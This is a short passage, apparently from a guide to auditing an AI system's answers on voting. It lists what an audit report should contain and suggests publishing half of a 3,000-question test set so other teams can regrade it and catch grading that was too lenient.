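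For the voting audit, the report should include the criterion, the dates, the grading rules, the results of the change test, and each request for access with the company's reply. The auditor could also publish half of the 3,000 questions with their answers and grades, and keep the other half for future tests. If another team regraded the published answers and found 20 false answers where the auditor had found six, readers would know that the auditor had graded too leniently.
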